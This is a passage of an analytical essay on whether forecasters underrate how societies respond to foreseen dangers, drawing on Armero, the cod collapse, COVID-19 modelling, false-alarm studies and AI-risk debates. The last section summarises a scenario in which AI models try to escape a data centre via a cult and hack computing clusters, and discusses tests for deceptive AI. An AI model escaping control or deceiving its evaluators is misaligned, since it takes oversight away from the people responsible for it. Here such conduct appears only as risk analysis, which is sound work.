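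The danger to Armero was foreseen, but the time of the eruption was not. The Los Angeles Times made this distinction two days after the eruption in the headline *But They Didn't Know When Volcano Would Erupt*. *Volcanic hazards and their mitigation*, a review of eruptions in the 1980s, calls the failed evacuation "puzzling" because sufficient warnings had been given. *Chronology of the principal scientific and governmental actions* (1990) is more forgiving, describing people who fumbled with an uncertain event in a way that can be "only appreciated in hindsight" and that might have happened anywhere. That judgment is fair for the ministers' decision in October not to evacuate, but less so for the failure on the final evening, when ash was already falling on a town that the official map marked as a likely target.

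Whether ministers ignored a clear warning about the cod fishery depends on the year. In 1985 the official assessments looked reassuring and the complaints came from fishermen who had a grievance against the trawlers, so the warning is clear only in hindsight. From 1989 scientists in the minister's own department were warning him, and they gave a figure. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, reexamines the popular lesson that scientists trusted the trawlers' catch rates too much, and cautions that the data don't support every lesson people have drawn from the collapse.

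The warnings of 1914 are the weakest by this test. People had predicted a great European war for decades, but the great powers had settled crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 and over the Balkans in 1912 and 1913. Austria-Hungary and Germany kept their plans secret until the ultimatum to Serbia. For everyone else, the crisis was plainly dangerous for only 12 days, though in retrospect it seems to have lasted over a month. The historian Niall Ferguson found that London bond prices barely reflected the danger until the last week of July, even though investors there would lose heavily in a war.

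### Failing to act and failing to predict it

Those investors made the opposite mistake to the one Schubert describes. They expected governments to settle the crisis, as they had settled earlier ones, but the governments did not. An investor who sold his bonds on 1 July because he thought nobody would stop the war would have been right, but the governments would still have failed to act.

The other cases also contain forecasts that were too hopeful about people. The Colombian government decided to wait, relying on the prediction that somebody would evacuate the town once the eruption began. When the Hurricane Pam exercise ended, the state's deputy director for emergency preparedness said that over the next 60 days officials would "polish the action plans". Thirteen months later they still had only a rushed draft of the transport plan. These officials recognized the danger but overestimated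 what they and their colleagues would get done about it, and an outside forecaster who took their plans at face value would have made the same error. The cod scientists of the early 1980s instead misjudged how many fish there were.

The four cases leave out the disasters that people prevented, including one that scientists helped to prevent with lessons from Armero. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was about to erupt, and the scientists there, some from an American team set up after Armero, again couldn't be sure of the day. They showed officials and residents a video of volcanic hazards, including the mudflow that had buried Armero. The authorities moved tens of thousands of people out before the main eruption on 15 June. Several hundred people died, many when roofs collapsed under wet ash, but the US Geological Survey estimates that the forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives.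 Anyone who had assumed that people would respond as they did at Armero would have predicted a far higher toll.

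## COVID-19, a slow start and then a sweeping response

In January and February 2020, most Western governments did little about COVID-19, despite the warning from China, where the virus was already spreading fast. In March and April, the same governments closed schools and shops, and hundreds of millions of people stayed at home, a response on a scale that few people had thought possible. People who expect society to sleepwalk into disasters cite the early delay, while those who suspect forecasters of sleepwalk bias cite the response that followed.

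### The lost weeks

Governments had rehearsed for a pandemic several times. In October 2016 British officials simulated a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country could not cope with a severe one. By June 2020 they had carried out fewer than half of the exercise's 22 recommendations. In 2019 American officials ran Crimson Contagion, in which a simulated flu virus from China killed 586,000 Americans. That October the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two partners held Event 201, in which an invented coronavirus killed 65 million people worldwide.

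Officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, its highest level of alarm at the time. Britain advised people to limit their contacts on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March, 53 days after the declaration.

Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. South Korea approved a commercial test in early February, when it had fewer than 20 known cases, and had tested more than 250,000 people by mid-March. Both had already had outbreaks of related viruses, SARS in Taiwan in 2003 and MERS in South Korea in 2015. By the end of 2020 Taiwan had recorded 7 deaths from COVID-19 and South Korea about 900, while the United Kingdom had recorded more than 70,000.

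Hot Air's *We are about to find out how robust civilization is*, a March 2020 commentary, said cases outside China were growing roughly tenfold every ten days, which means they doubled about every three days. At that rate, a government that waits a week faces about five times as many infections, and one that waits two weeks faces about 25 times as many. If cases double only every five days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2.6. An official who believes the slower figure when the faster one is true will therefore expect about half as many infections after a week's delay as there will be.

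The public inquiry into Britain's response reported in November 2025. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), all four of the country's governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat, partly because the health department had assured them that Britain was well prepared. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month". The prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meetings of the government's emergency committee that month, and work slowed over the school half-term break.

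The inquiry concluded that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The figure comes from a model and matches a 2021 estimate by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London, in which the earlier lockdown cuts first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. That is a reduction by a factor of 1.9, far less than the factor of five in the simple arithmetic. The most likely reason is that the epidemic was already slowing in the week before the lockdown, because people were following the advice of 16 March or had become cautious on their own. The estimate of 25,600 deaths is also uncertain, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400.

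The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also thought that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. In its view, governments were right to lock down on 23 March, but only because they had wasted the weeks in which milder measures could have worked.

### How Report 9 turned into a forecast

The best-known projection of the pandemic appeared on 16 March, the day of Britain's first restrictions. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9, simulated how the virus would spread through households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They projected that 81% of the population would catch the virus if nobody did anything. These figures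 imply about 470,000 deaths among Great Britain's 65 million people, close to the detailed simulation's 510,000. The simulation projected 2.2 million deaths in the United States.

Report 9 contains conditional forecasts of the kind that the engineers could publish for their dam:

| Response | Projected deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
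| The sick and their households isolate and over-70s limit their contacts, for three to four months | about 250,000 |
| Everyone limits their contacts, the sick and their households isolate, and schools close whenever intensive care cases pass a threshold | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years |

Ferguson and colleagues called the first of these scenarios "unlikely" and thought it "highly likely" that people would change their behaviour even without government orders. But they also wrote that they "would predict" 510,000 deaths in an unmitigated epidemic, and some coverage dropped the condition. The World Economic Forum (2020) kept it in its summary, under the heading "Do nothing", but the Healthcare Purchasing News headline *COVID-19 predicted to infect 81% of US population* left it out. According to Truth or Fiction (2020), Neil Ferguson had described the results as "concrete estimates of the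 scale of the threat", which sounds like a warning.

On 25 March, two days into the lockdown, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths might now stay below 20,000. Some commentators said he had abandoned his forecast of half a million. He answered that his estimate of how deadly the virus was had not changed, and that the lower figure assumed the strict measures then in force. President Trump, by contrast, repeatedly cited the same report's figure of 2.2 million as the number of deaths his government had prevented or might prevent.

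The forecasts that did allow for a response were too optimistic. England alone had about 48,600 deaths in the first wave, more than twice Ferguson's figure for the whole UK. At the end of March 2020 the White House projected 100,000 to 240,000 American deaths if people followed its guidelines, and deaths there passed 240,000 that November. Most of Report 9's projections for the strictest measures were also far too low, partly because they assumed that governments would act as soon as intensive care cases reached a fixed number, and would keep doing so for two years.

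The no-response figures were only about twice the eventual toll. The United Kingdom had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19 by the end of 2023, according to The Week's *UK's COVID lockdown delay led to 23 000 excess deaths inquiry concludes* (2025), and the United States had recorded more than 1.1 million. The closeness is partly a coincidence, because the deaths came over nearly four years, from several variants of the virus, and vaccines prevented many more. Still, the gap is much smaller than for the Ebola projection, which was 19 times too high. Anyone who declared Report 9 refuted in June 2020 did so before the larger winter wave.

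### Caution without orders

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tried to measure how much of the response in the United States came from legal orders and how much from people's own choices. They used mobile phone data on visits to 2.25 million businesses between 1 March and 16 May 2020 (NBER, *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*). Commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, often include several counties, and some of these closed their businesses earlier than others. This allowed Goolsbee and Syverson to compare similar shops in the same local economy, some under a shutdown order and some not.

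Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and the orders accounted for only 7 of those points. Customers began staying away before the orders took effect, and they stayed away more in counties with more COVID deaths. They also moved from large, busy shops to smaller, quieter ones, as people afraid of infection would. When states lifted their orders, trade recovered only slightly.

The 7 points are probably a minimum for the effect of government action, because a comparison between neighbouring counties can't detect anything that affected both, such as the president's declaration of a national emergency on 13 March or the sight of other states locking down. Shop visits are also only one way a virus spreads. In England, Knock and colleagues found that only the national lockdown consistently brought the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1, the level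 under which an epidemic shrinks. Voluntary caution can slow an epidemic a great deal without ending it.

Leaving out this caution also exaggerates what lockdowns achieved. Another team at Imperial estimated that eleven European countries had averted 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020. The team compared actual deaths with those in a model without interventions, according to Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) gives the British share as 470,000 and attributes it to lockdown. But the comparison assumes that Europeans would have kept shopping and commuting as usual while half a million Britons died in about two months. Report 9 had called that assumption unlikely, and the American shop data suggest the same.

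Epidemiologists can build the caution into their models. Joshua Weitz and colleagues (2020) let transmission fall as daily deaths rise. In the simplest version, the reproduction number is *R*₀/(1 + *d*/*c*), where *R*₀ is the reproduction number without any caution, *d* is daily deaths, and *c* is the number of daily deaths at which caution halves transmission. The epidemic grows while deaths are few and stops growing when the reproduction number reaches 1, which happens when *d* = *c*(*R*₀ − 1).

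If people halve transmission when 5 in every million are dying each day, then with Report 9's *R*₀ of 2.4, deaths level off at 7 per million a day, or about 470 a day in a country of 67 million. If deaths fall, people relax and the epidemic grows again, and if deaths rise, people stay at home. Because deaths follow infections by several weeks, people react late, and deaths can swing above and below the plateau. Weitz and colleagues therefore expected plateaus and repeated waves where older models showed a single tall peak.

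The plateau is self-consistent, as 41% was for the dam, but it is still a bad outcome. At 470 deaths a day, about 170,000 people would die in a year unless growing immunity slowed the virus. If people react only to visible deaths, the epidemic will stay at whatever death rate frightens them enough to take precautions.

### Lessons that writers on AI drew

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a LessWrong post from June 2020, makes the most detailed case that forecasters had underrated the response, and admits to the same error. (X-risks are existential risks.) It proposes a "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to", a phrase from a comic novel by Terry Pratchett. The post argues that governments and individuals react to immediate danger more strongly than many people expected, although they plan ahead as badly as everyone feared.

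His evidence is a list of forecasts that turned out too gloomy. On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned that governments that copied only surface features of China's policy shouldn't have high hopes, but two months later countries from New Zealand to Germany had suppressed the virus that way. Behavioural scientists advising the British government doubted that people would obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. Tara Kirk Sell, who studies pandemic preparedness at the centre that ran Event 201, said she had not had much faith in stay-at-home orders before she saw them work.

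Another of his examples is weaker. On 1 March a LessWrong user, Wei Dai, predicted that half the world would be infected and 190 to 760 million people would die. Half the world is about 3.9 billion people, so he must have expected the virus to kill 5 to 20% of those infected. With Report 9's fatality rate of 0.9%, he would have predicted 35 million deaths. The post acknowledges that early estimates of how many patients would need hospital care were much too high, but says this can't explain wrong forecasts of how many people would catch the virus. Yet in 2022 *The Lancet* published an estimate that about 44% of the world had caught it at least once by November 2021. Wei Dai's main mistake was overestimating how deadly the virus was. He was nearly right about how far it would spread, though infections were delayed long enough for many people to get vaccinated first.

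The list also includes only forecasts that were wrong in one direction. The White House's projection, Ferguson's figure of 20,000 and the assurances British ministers received in February were wrong in the opposite direction. The post shows that many intelligent people made the error Schubert describes, but not that they made it more often than the opposite error.

Schubert commented under the post that he had called this tendency sleepwalk bias. The writer answered that sleepwalk bias seemed to be the mirror image of the Morituri effect and that they had found the same phenomenon independently. He asked whether Schubert had used the idea to make any predictions in advance. He had made only "a light suggestion" in mid-March that things might go better than expected, and did not say plainly that people had been wrong until April, when much of the evidence was in. Schubert replied by quoting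 an economist friend's remark from 9 March. The friend also said that economists often err the other way, because in many of their models people take the future fully into account.

Another commenter argued that the response was strong because staying at home protected the people who did it as well as everyone else, so fear was enough to motivate them, even without public spirit. This would also explain why governments did so little in January and February, when acting meant protecting someone else in the future. If that is right, the response is weak evidence of how people would react to dangers that individuals can't protect themselves against. The American data support this commenter, since shoppers responded to deaths in their own county.

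Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, drew a gloomier lesson in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy over years instead of suddenly. By the definition she uses, world output doubles within four years before it ever doubles within one. Many people find this reassuring because society would have time to learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argues that the pandemic offered all three opportunities and that most institutions missed them. They failed to apply the lessons of SARS to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning in which they could have bought protective equipment and built up testing. People were still calling the virus "just like the flu" as late as March 2020,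 so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical.

She later added evidence on both sides. Britain delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant in late 2020 because the government didn't want to cancel Christmas, although officials knew by then how much harm delay does. But governments generally reacted faster to Omicron a year later, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least against dangers similar to ones they have already faced. Taiwan and South Korea are further evidence of this.

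By 2023 the comparison between AI and COVID-19 had become a reason for optimism. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that about 300 researchers were working on how to keep advanced AI under human control, against perhaps 100,000 working on AI in general. He wrote that talking about AI risk was "like yelling about covid in Feb 2020". He remembered despairing that February because nobody seemed to care, then watching America lock down within a couple of weeks. None of his friends had expected such an intense response, and he thought something similar would happen with AI. He didn't think this was a reason to relax, and called for an effort on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce vaccines in under a year.

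One commenter on the post agreed and added that humanity seemed good at solving problems just in time. Another replied that COVID-19 had been an easy problem, which early border closures, testing or a stockpile of good masks could have contained cheaply. He thought people tend to suffer 10 to 100 times more damage from big risks than they need to, so if a perfect response to AI would still lose 1% of the future's value, the real response might lose 10 to 100%. The first commenter objected that nobody can measure what a perfect response would have achieved.

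South Korea offers a rough comparison. By the end of 2020 the United Kingdom had about 60 times as many deaths per person, which is within the second reader's range. By the end of 2023 it had about five times as many, which is outside his range. The gap narrowed because South Korea's large waves came later, after most people there had been vaccinated. Applying either result to AI would be a large extrapolation.

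### When the first weeks decide

The late response to COVID-19 still helped a great deal because a virus spreads gradually. Antibody surveys cited under *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* suggest that only 6 to 7% of people in Britain had caught it by late July 2020. The government locked down too late for tens of thousands of people, but more than nine in ten people in Britain could still be protected. Governments could also correct their mistakes in the next wave. If a danger becomes irreversible, a response after that point protects nothing, however hard people try.

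The post's writer accepts this limit. He thinks the same late measures would have worked perfectly with an *R*₀ of 1.5 to 2 and would clearly have been inadequate with an *R*₀ of 8. In the simple model of voluntary caution, an *R*₀ of 8 raises daily deaths at the plateau from 470 to about 2,300. He imagines an AI crisis in which officials deny the danger for a couple of years and then suddenly ban or restrict development, either right before the disaster or "when it is already too late".

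A delay of two or three months, like that of 2020, does little harm if the danger grows over years and people can see it growing. But the better comparison for such a danger is the years before 2020, when officials had exercises and reports but no patients, and did little. If the danger grows over weeks, the delay decides the outcome. The pandemic is good evidence that such a delay is likely, since Western governments took many weeks to act even though they had plans, laboratories, a formal declaration of emergency and pictures of overwhelmed hospitals in Wuhan.

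This changes the estimate for a forecaster who cites March 2020 as a reason for optimism. The forecaster in the earlier example puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% without a serious response and 10% with one, and thinks a serious response is 90% likely, which gives 14% overall. If only a third of such responses come in time to matter, the chance of a timely one is 30%, and the overall estimate rises to 38%.

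## Whether the historical record shows a bias

Schubert's claim is about an average, so testing it requires comparing how often people failed to act against dangers with how often forecasters expected them to fail. The comparison requires cases selected without regard to how they turned out. Ozone depletion, Armero and New Orleans can't provide such an average, because people remember them for their outcomes.

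### What the record leaves out

Some averted disasters drop out of the record because of the preparedness paradox. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that people no longer talk about the ozone hole or acid rain, and suggested that neither had ever been worth worrying about.

Suppose people avert 60 of 100 real dangers, but later dismiss half of those 60 as false alarms. The record then contains 30 averted disasters and 40 that happened, so people seem to have failed to avert 57% of the dangers, when the true figure is 40%. A forecaster who learned from this record would expect too much sleepwalking, so the preparedness paradox may be one cause of the bias. Critics relying on the same record would wrongly accuse forecasters of inventing the 30 dismissed dangers.

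Failures leave behind public inquiries, lawsuits and memorials, and researchers collect them to learn from them. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, with volumes published in 2001 and 2013, covers hazards to health and the environment. In every case study in the first volume, authorities had early warnings and took no preventive action. Like a collection of predictable surprises, a set made up only of ignored warnings can't show how often people ignore warnings.

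People also remember forecasts that failed spectacularly. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did. Critics who collect famous forecasts will therefore tend to find overconfident ones, and may blame scientists for errors that other people mostly made.

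Many warnings never enter the record. An engineer tells a manager that a valve is cracked, the manager replaces it, and no historian hears of it. These omissions make people look less responsive than they are. Historians also miss warnings that a manager ignored without anything going wrong, which makes people look more responsive. Nobody knows which omission is larger. Optimistic forecasts are probably missing more often than pessimistic ones, because someone who assumes the authorities will deal with a problem seldom publishes that assumption.

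### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate the risk of disasters that could kill everyone when they judge it from the past, because nobody is left to record the ones that do. Suppose an enormous volcanic eruption had a 50% chance of happening during human evolution, and humans had a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have the eruption, and humans survive in 50 of those. They also survive in the 500 worlds without an eruption. So only 50 of the 550 inhabited worlds, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, and survivors who relied on the historical frequency would put the risk 5.5 times too low.

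In general, the risk estimated from the historical record is too low by a factor of (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, where *P* is the probability of the catastrophe and *Q* is the probability that humans survive it. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable estimate of the probability of events that would certainly cause extinction. They write mainly about natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts. For asteroid impacts, scientists can partly avoid the problem by counting asteroids as well as craters.

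The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees, arguing in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that survivors must also consider how likely they were to survive. Suppose they don't know whether the eruption had a 50% or a 10% chance of happening, and at first think the two equally likely. They had a 55% chance of surviving in the first case and a 91% chance in the second, so their survival favours the lower risk. The absence of an eruption from their past is weak evidence, because survivors would find none 91% of the time in the first case and 99% of the time in the second. But multiplying the chance of surviving by the chance that survivors find no eruption gives 50% in the first case and 90% in the second, the same figures that an immortal observer, who was never in danger, would use for the chance of no eruption. The survivors and the immortal observer would therefore both conclude that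 the higher risk has a probability of 36%.

Thomas therefore thinks that the record is a reliable guide and that the two effects cancel out. His view depends on whether survivors can count their own survival as evidence. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that they cannot, because observers always find that their own planet has survived, however often disasters sterilise others. Thomas replies that people should reason from the evidence they have, even if they could not have had any other. His argument seems stronger.

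Even if Thomas is right, a short record without an extinction is only weak evidence of safety. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If the annual chance of a war that killed everyone had been 1%, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of surviving until now. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, which is good evidence that natural extinctions are rare, but they had no nuclear weapons for nearly all of that time.

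### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Before publishing its first volume, the European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for cases in which precautions had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

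They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if it passed two tests. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk didn't exist. To judge the evidence, they looked first at international scientific reviews, then at national ones, and at individual studies only if neither existed. Their verdicts were as follows:

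| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Alarm raised but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

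The other three genuine false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that authorities ignored.

That conclusion goes beyond their evidence. Most of the 88 cases came from a few writers who collected examples of overreaction. For example, 28 appear in the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The 4 out of 88 is therefore the share of critics' accusations that held up under strict rules, and does not measure how often warnings in general are false. Comparing it with the agency's cases of ignored warnings would also be unfair, because the agency's editors chose those cases for being ignored.

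The rules for counting false alarms also keep their share low. The claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism was false, but it doesn't count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be false alarms, the share would rise from 5% to 41%. Some probably will. Mobile phones are one of the uncertain cases, and a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization concluded that they probably don't cause brain cancer.

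Hansen and Tickner's verdicts are also open to dispute. They build on an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the article used questionable criteria, which labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". For instance, the list of real risks includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which food regulators generally consider safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but think their main findings would stand.

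Their review does show that lists of false alarms contain real dangers. The 28 real risks include ozone depletion and acid rain, both of which Walsh dismissed. Anyone who treated the critics' lists as records of failed predictions would count forecasters as wrong about dangers they had correctly identified.

Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, used a better sample in *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had compiled in a 1977 book, when many were still unresolved. Mazur judged them again with decades of further evidence and found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to a review of his book in the magazine *Resources*.

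This is a false-alarm rate of 42%, against Hansen and Tickner's 5%. The two figures use different definitions, but the gap shows how much the rate depends on who draws up the list. With only 31 cases, Mazur's figure is also compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 60%. He found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised institutions were more often true than those from government agents or campaign groups. Heavily publicised warnings were neither more nor less likely to be true than others.

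These researchers studied whether the dangers were real. Testing for sleepwalk bias also requires knowing how forecasters expected people to respond, which none of them recorded.

### A proper test

The commenter under Schubert's post who asked for a representative sample of predictions and warnings didn't explain how to collect one. Researchers could start with archives that recorded statements before anyone knew the outcome, such as the proceedings of a parliament and all issues of several newspapers and scientific journals from 1950 to 2000. Before searching, they would set a rule for what to include, such as every statement that a named danger will or won't do serious harm by a certain date. They would then draw statements at random. The rule must include reassuring statements, because the errors in a sample of only alarms would mostly be pessimistic ones. A hundred statements about the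 same famine should count as one case, because they share one outcome.

Two people would then separately classify each statement as a prediction, a warning or unclear. A phrase such as "unless the government acts" marks a warning, while Ehrlich's claim that millions would starve whatever anyone did is a prediction. They shouldn't know what happened afterwards, so someone would have to remove names and dates, though this wouldn't completely disguise famous cases. Many statements would remain unclear, so researchers could calculate the result twice, counting these first as predictions and then as warnings, to see whether the choice matters.

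For each danger, specialists who hadn't seen the forecasts would estimate how large the risk would have been if nobody had responded, and how much remained after the actual response. They could do this fairly precisely for ozone depletion but only within a wide range for Y2K. Scorers would also need a rule for what counts as a serious response, such as one that removed at least half of the risk. Without one, they could decide each case to suit themselves, as people did when they argued over whether the world had "fixed" Hitler.

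Scoring the forecasts means working out how likely each forecaster thought a serious response was. If a forecaster puts the risk at *u* without a serious response, at *v* with one and at *f* overall, then the implied probability of a serious response is

*r* = (*u* − *f*)/(*u* − *v*).

A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% without a serious response, 10% with one, and 42% overall must think a serious response is 20% likely. The researchers would compare the average of this implied probability, *r*, with the share of dangers that met a serious response. If the average is 40% and people responded seriously to 55% of the dangers, the forecasters have a sleepwalk bias of 15 points.

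This calculation needs the forecaster's own *u* and *v*. If he published only *f*, the researchers would have to use the specialists' figures for the other two, and any mistake he made about the danger would look like a mistake about how people respond. Suppose the specialists put the risks at 50% and 10%, but the forecaster privately believed 80% and 20%. An overall forecast of 44% would mean he thought a serious response was 60% likely, but the researchers would calculate 15% and accuse him of sleepwalk bias.

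The number of separate dangers matters more than the number of forecasts. With 30 dangers, chance alone could move the observed share of serious responses by about 18 percentage points either way, enough to hide a bias of 15 points. With 100 dangers, the margin falls to about 10 points. Testing Schubert's guess that forecasters don't distinguish enough between easy and hard dangers would take about 100 of each kind, and that many well-documented dangers would be hard to find.

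Nobody appears to have carried out such a test, and the main obstacle may be that most old statements contain no probabilities. It would be easier to ask forecasters now for *u*, *v* and *f* for several dozen dangers over the next ten years, then wait for the results. This would avoid hindsight and forgotten cases, but the specialists would still have to estimate what would have happened without a response.

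### What bounded disasters can tell about unprecedented ones

A base rate from such a test would come almost entirely from disasters that most people were bound to survive. People often deal with these by trial and error. Governments had to strengthen the Montreal Protocol before it could save the ozone layer, but a researcher would still count the case as a success. If a danger allows only one attempt, people can't correct a first attempt that falls short, so it would count as a failure.

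Suppose people avert 70 of 100 bounded disasters, but in 40 of those 70 the first attempt fails and a later one succeeds. For a danger that allows only one attempt, the relevant success rate is 30%. A forecaster who used 70% would be far too optimistic, even though the figure came from an unbiased sample. But 30% may be too low, because people who took the first attempt seriously might do better if they knew it was their only one. We can't tell from bounded disasters how much better.

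Experience of past disasters can also lead people to overreact. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, one fatally, with a flu virus resembling the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Because officials remembered that vaccines had come too late in the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population, at a cost of $135 million. The programme vaccinated about 40 million people and caused some deaths, but the pandemic never came.

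People have no memory of past harm to prompt them to act against an unprecedented danger. Several governments did ban CFC sprays before anyone had measured ozone loss, but those bans were cheap, and governments did little more until scientists discovered the ozone hole. Base rates from bounded disasters are therefore better evidence of how often people react to a visible danger than of how often they act in time against one they have never experienced.

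## AI scenarios that assume an inattentive society

Many stories of catastrophe from advanced AI assume that almost nobody reacts. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI testing group Apollo Research, published a story about how he realistically imagined the coming decades. In the story, someone uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people and dies out only because it kills its hosts faster than it spreads. Another model tries to found a cult that will free it from its data centre. A medical model hacks a large cluster of computers and contacts strangers about an unspecified experiment. People worry about each incident, but forget it as quickly as "an oil spill in the 2010s or a crypto scam in 2022".

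Schubert objected in a comment that people would react much more strongly to harm from AI than to oil spills. People understand oil spills, and one spill doesn't make them expect a growing series of others. Harm from a new and poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year would make them worry about what the next version could do.

The comparison also understates what happens after an oil spill. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for more than four months, and the spill cost BP about $65 billion. The founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, received a 25-year prison sentence. The public lost interest long before the courts and regulators finished. But deepwater drilling resumed, so even an expensive response can leave a dangerous activity in place.

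### Barnett's case against the assumption

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, called this premise the "assumption of an inattentive humanity". Under this assumption, society either fails to notice the risks of AI until it is too late or does little about them. Barnett thought the events of 2023 had disproved it. That year President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain hosted an international summit, Congress held a hearing on AI risk, leading scientists signed a statement on the risk of extinction, and an open letter called for a pause in training larger models. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy, so he expected governments to do more as it became more powerful.

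Barnett found the assumption clearest in older stories of a sudden takeover. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement building an AI that learns to improve itself, and he expected the rest to take weeks or hours. People in such a story can't respond because they see nothing until the end. Yudkowsky later argued that there would be "no fire alarm" for AGI. Barnett thinks the basement story is now very unlikely, at least in its literal form. A writer who drops that story but still assumes an inattentive society needs another reason for the assumption.

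He gave three reasons to expect a serious response. People think ahead and often listen to well-informed experts. AI capabilities will grow noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to demonstrate and study failures. And people don't want to be killed by AI.

This argument relies mostly on the danger growing gradually and noticeably. Canada's fisheries minister had expert advice and strong reasons to want the cod to survive, but still set the catch limit far too high. If a dangerous AI system looks much like the harmless one that came before it, people could listen to experts, care about safety and still do too little.

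The events of 2023 are also better evidence that people paid attention to AI risk than that they were protected from it, since a hearing or a statement doesn't by itself make any AI system safer. Barnett inferred from the timing of these events that impressive new language models had prompted them, rather than any special push by people already worried about AI risk. That is only partly convincing, because although the new models made others listen, groups that were already worried supplied much of the message. The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute and the extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety, both of which were working to reduce such risks before ChatGPT appeared.

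Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told Barnett that he didn't expect governments to require any tests that a deceptive AI couldn't pass. Barnett disagreed and expected American rules to include sensible precautions, such as testing a model in a simulated world, questioning altered copies of it, or having another model check its answers for lies. He gave this forecast a probability and a deadline. He didn't claim that these methods would catch every deception, but he thought that if deception proved very hard to detect, evidence of this would accumulate and regulators would adapt.

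Barnett worried that rules would be hasty. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with support from both parties. It made it illegal to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for people who didn't infringe any copyright. Some critics think this discouraged encryption research and made computers less secure, while hardly reducing piracy. Barnett therefore urged people worried about AI to spend less effort on getting rules passed and more on making them good. If too many of them followed this advice, the rules he took for granted might become less likely, so his forecast could also be self-defeating.

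One reader suggested that the assumption came from the politics of the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the early writers on AI risk were libertarians who expected little from governments. Barnett replied that he shared much of that background and had still expected governments to regulate a frightening new technology, though not always thoughtfully. The reader also noted that some of the best-known models of AI progress leave out any political response, including "Bio Anchors", which estimates when there will be enough computing power for transformative AI. He wanted their makers to say so prominently.

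### Whether the case for ruin needs inattention

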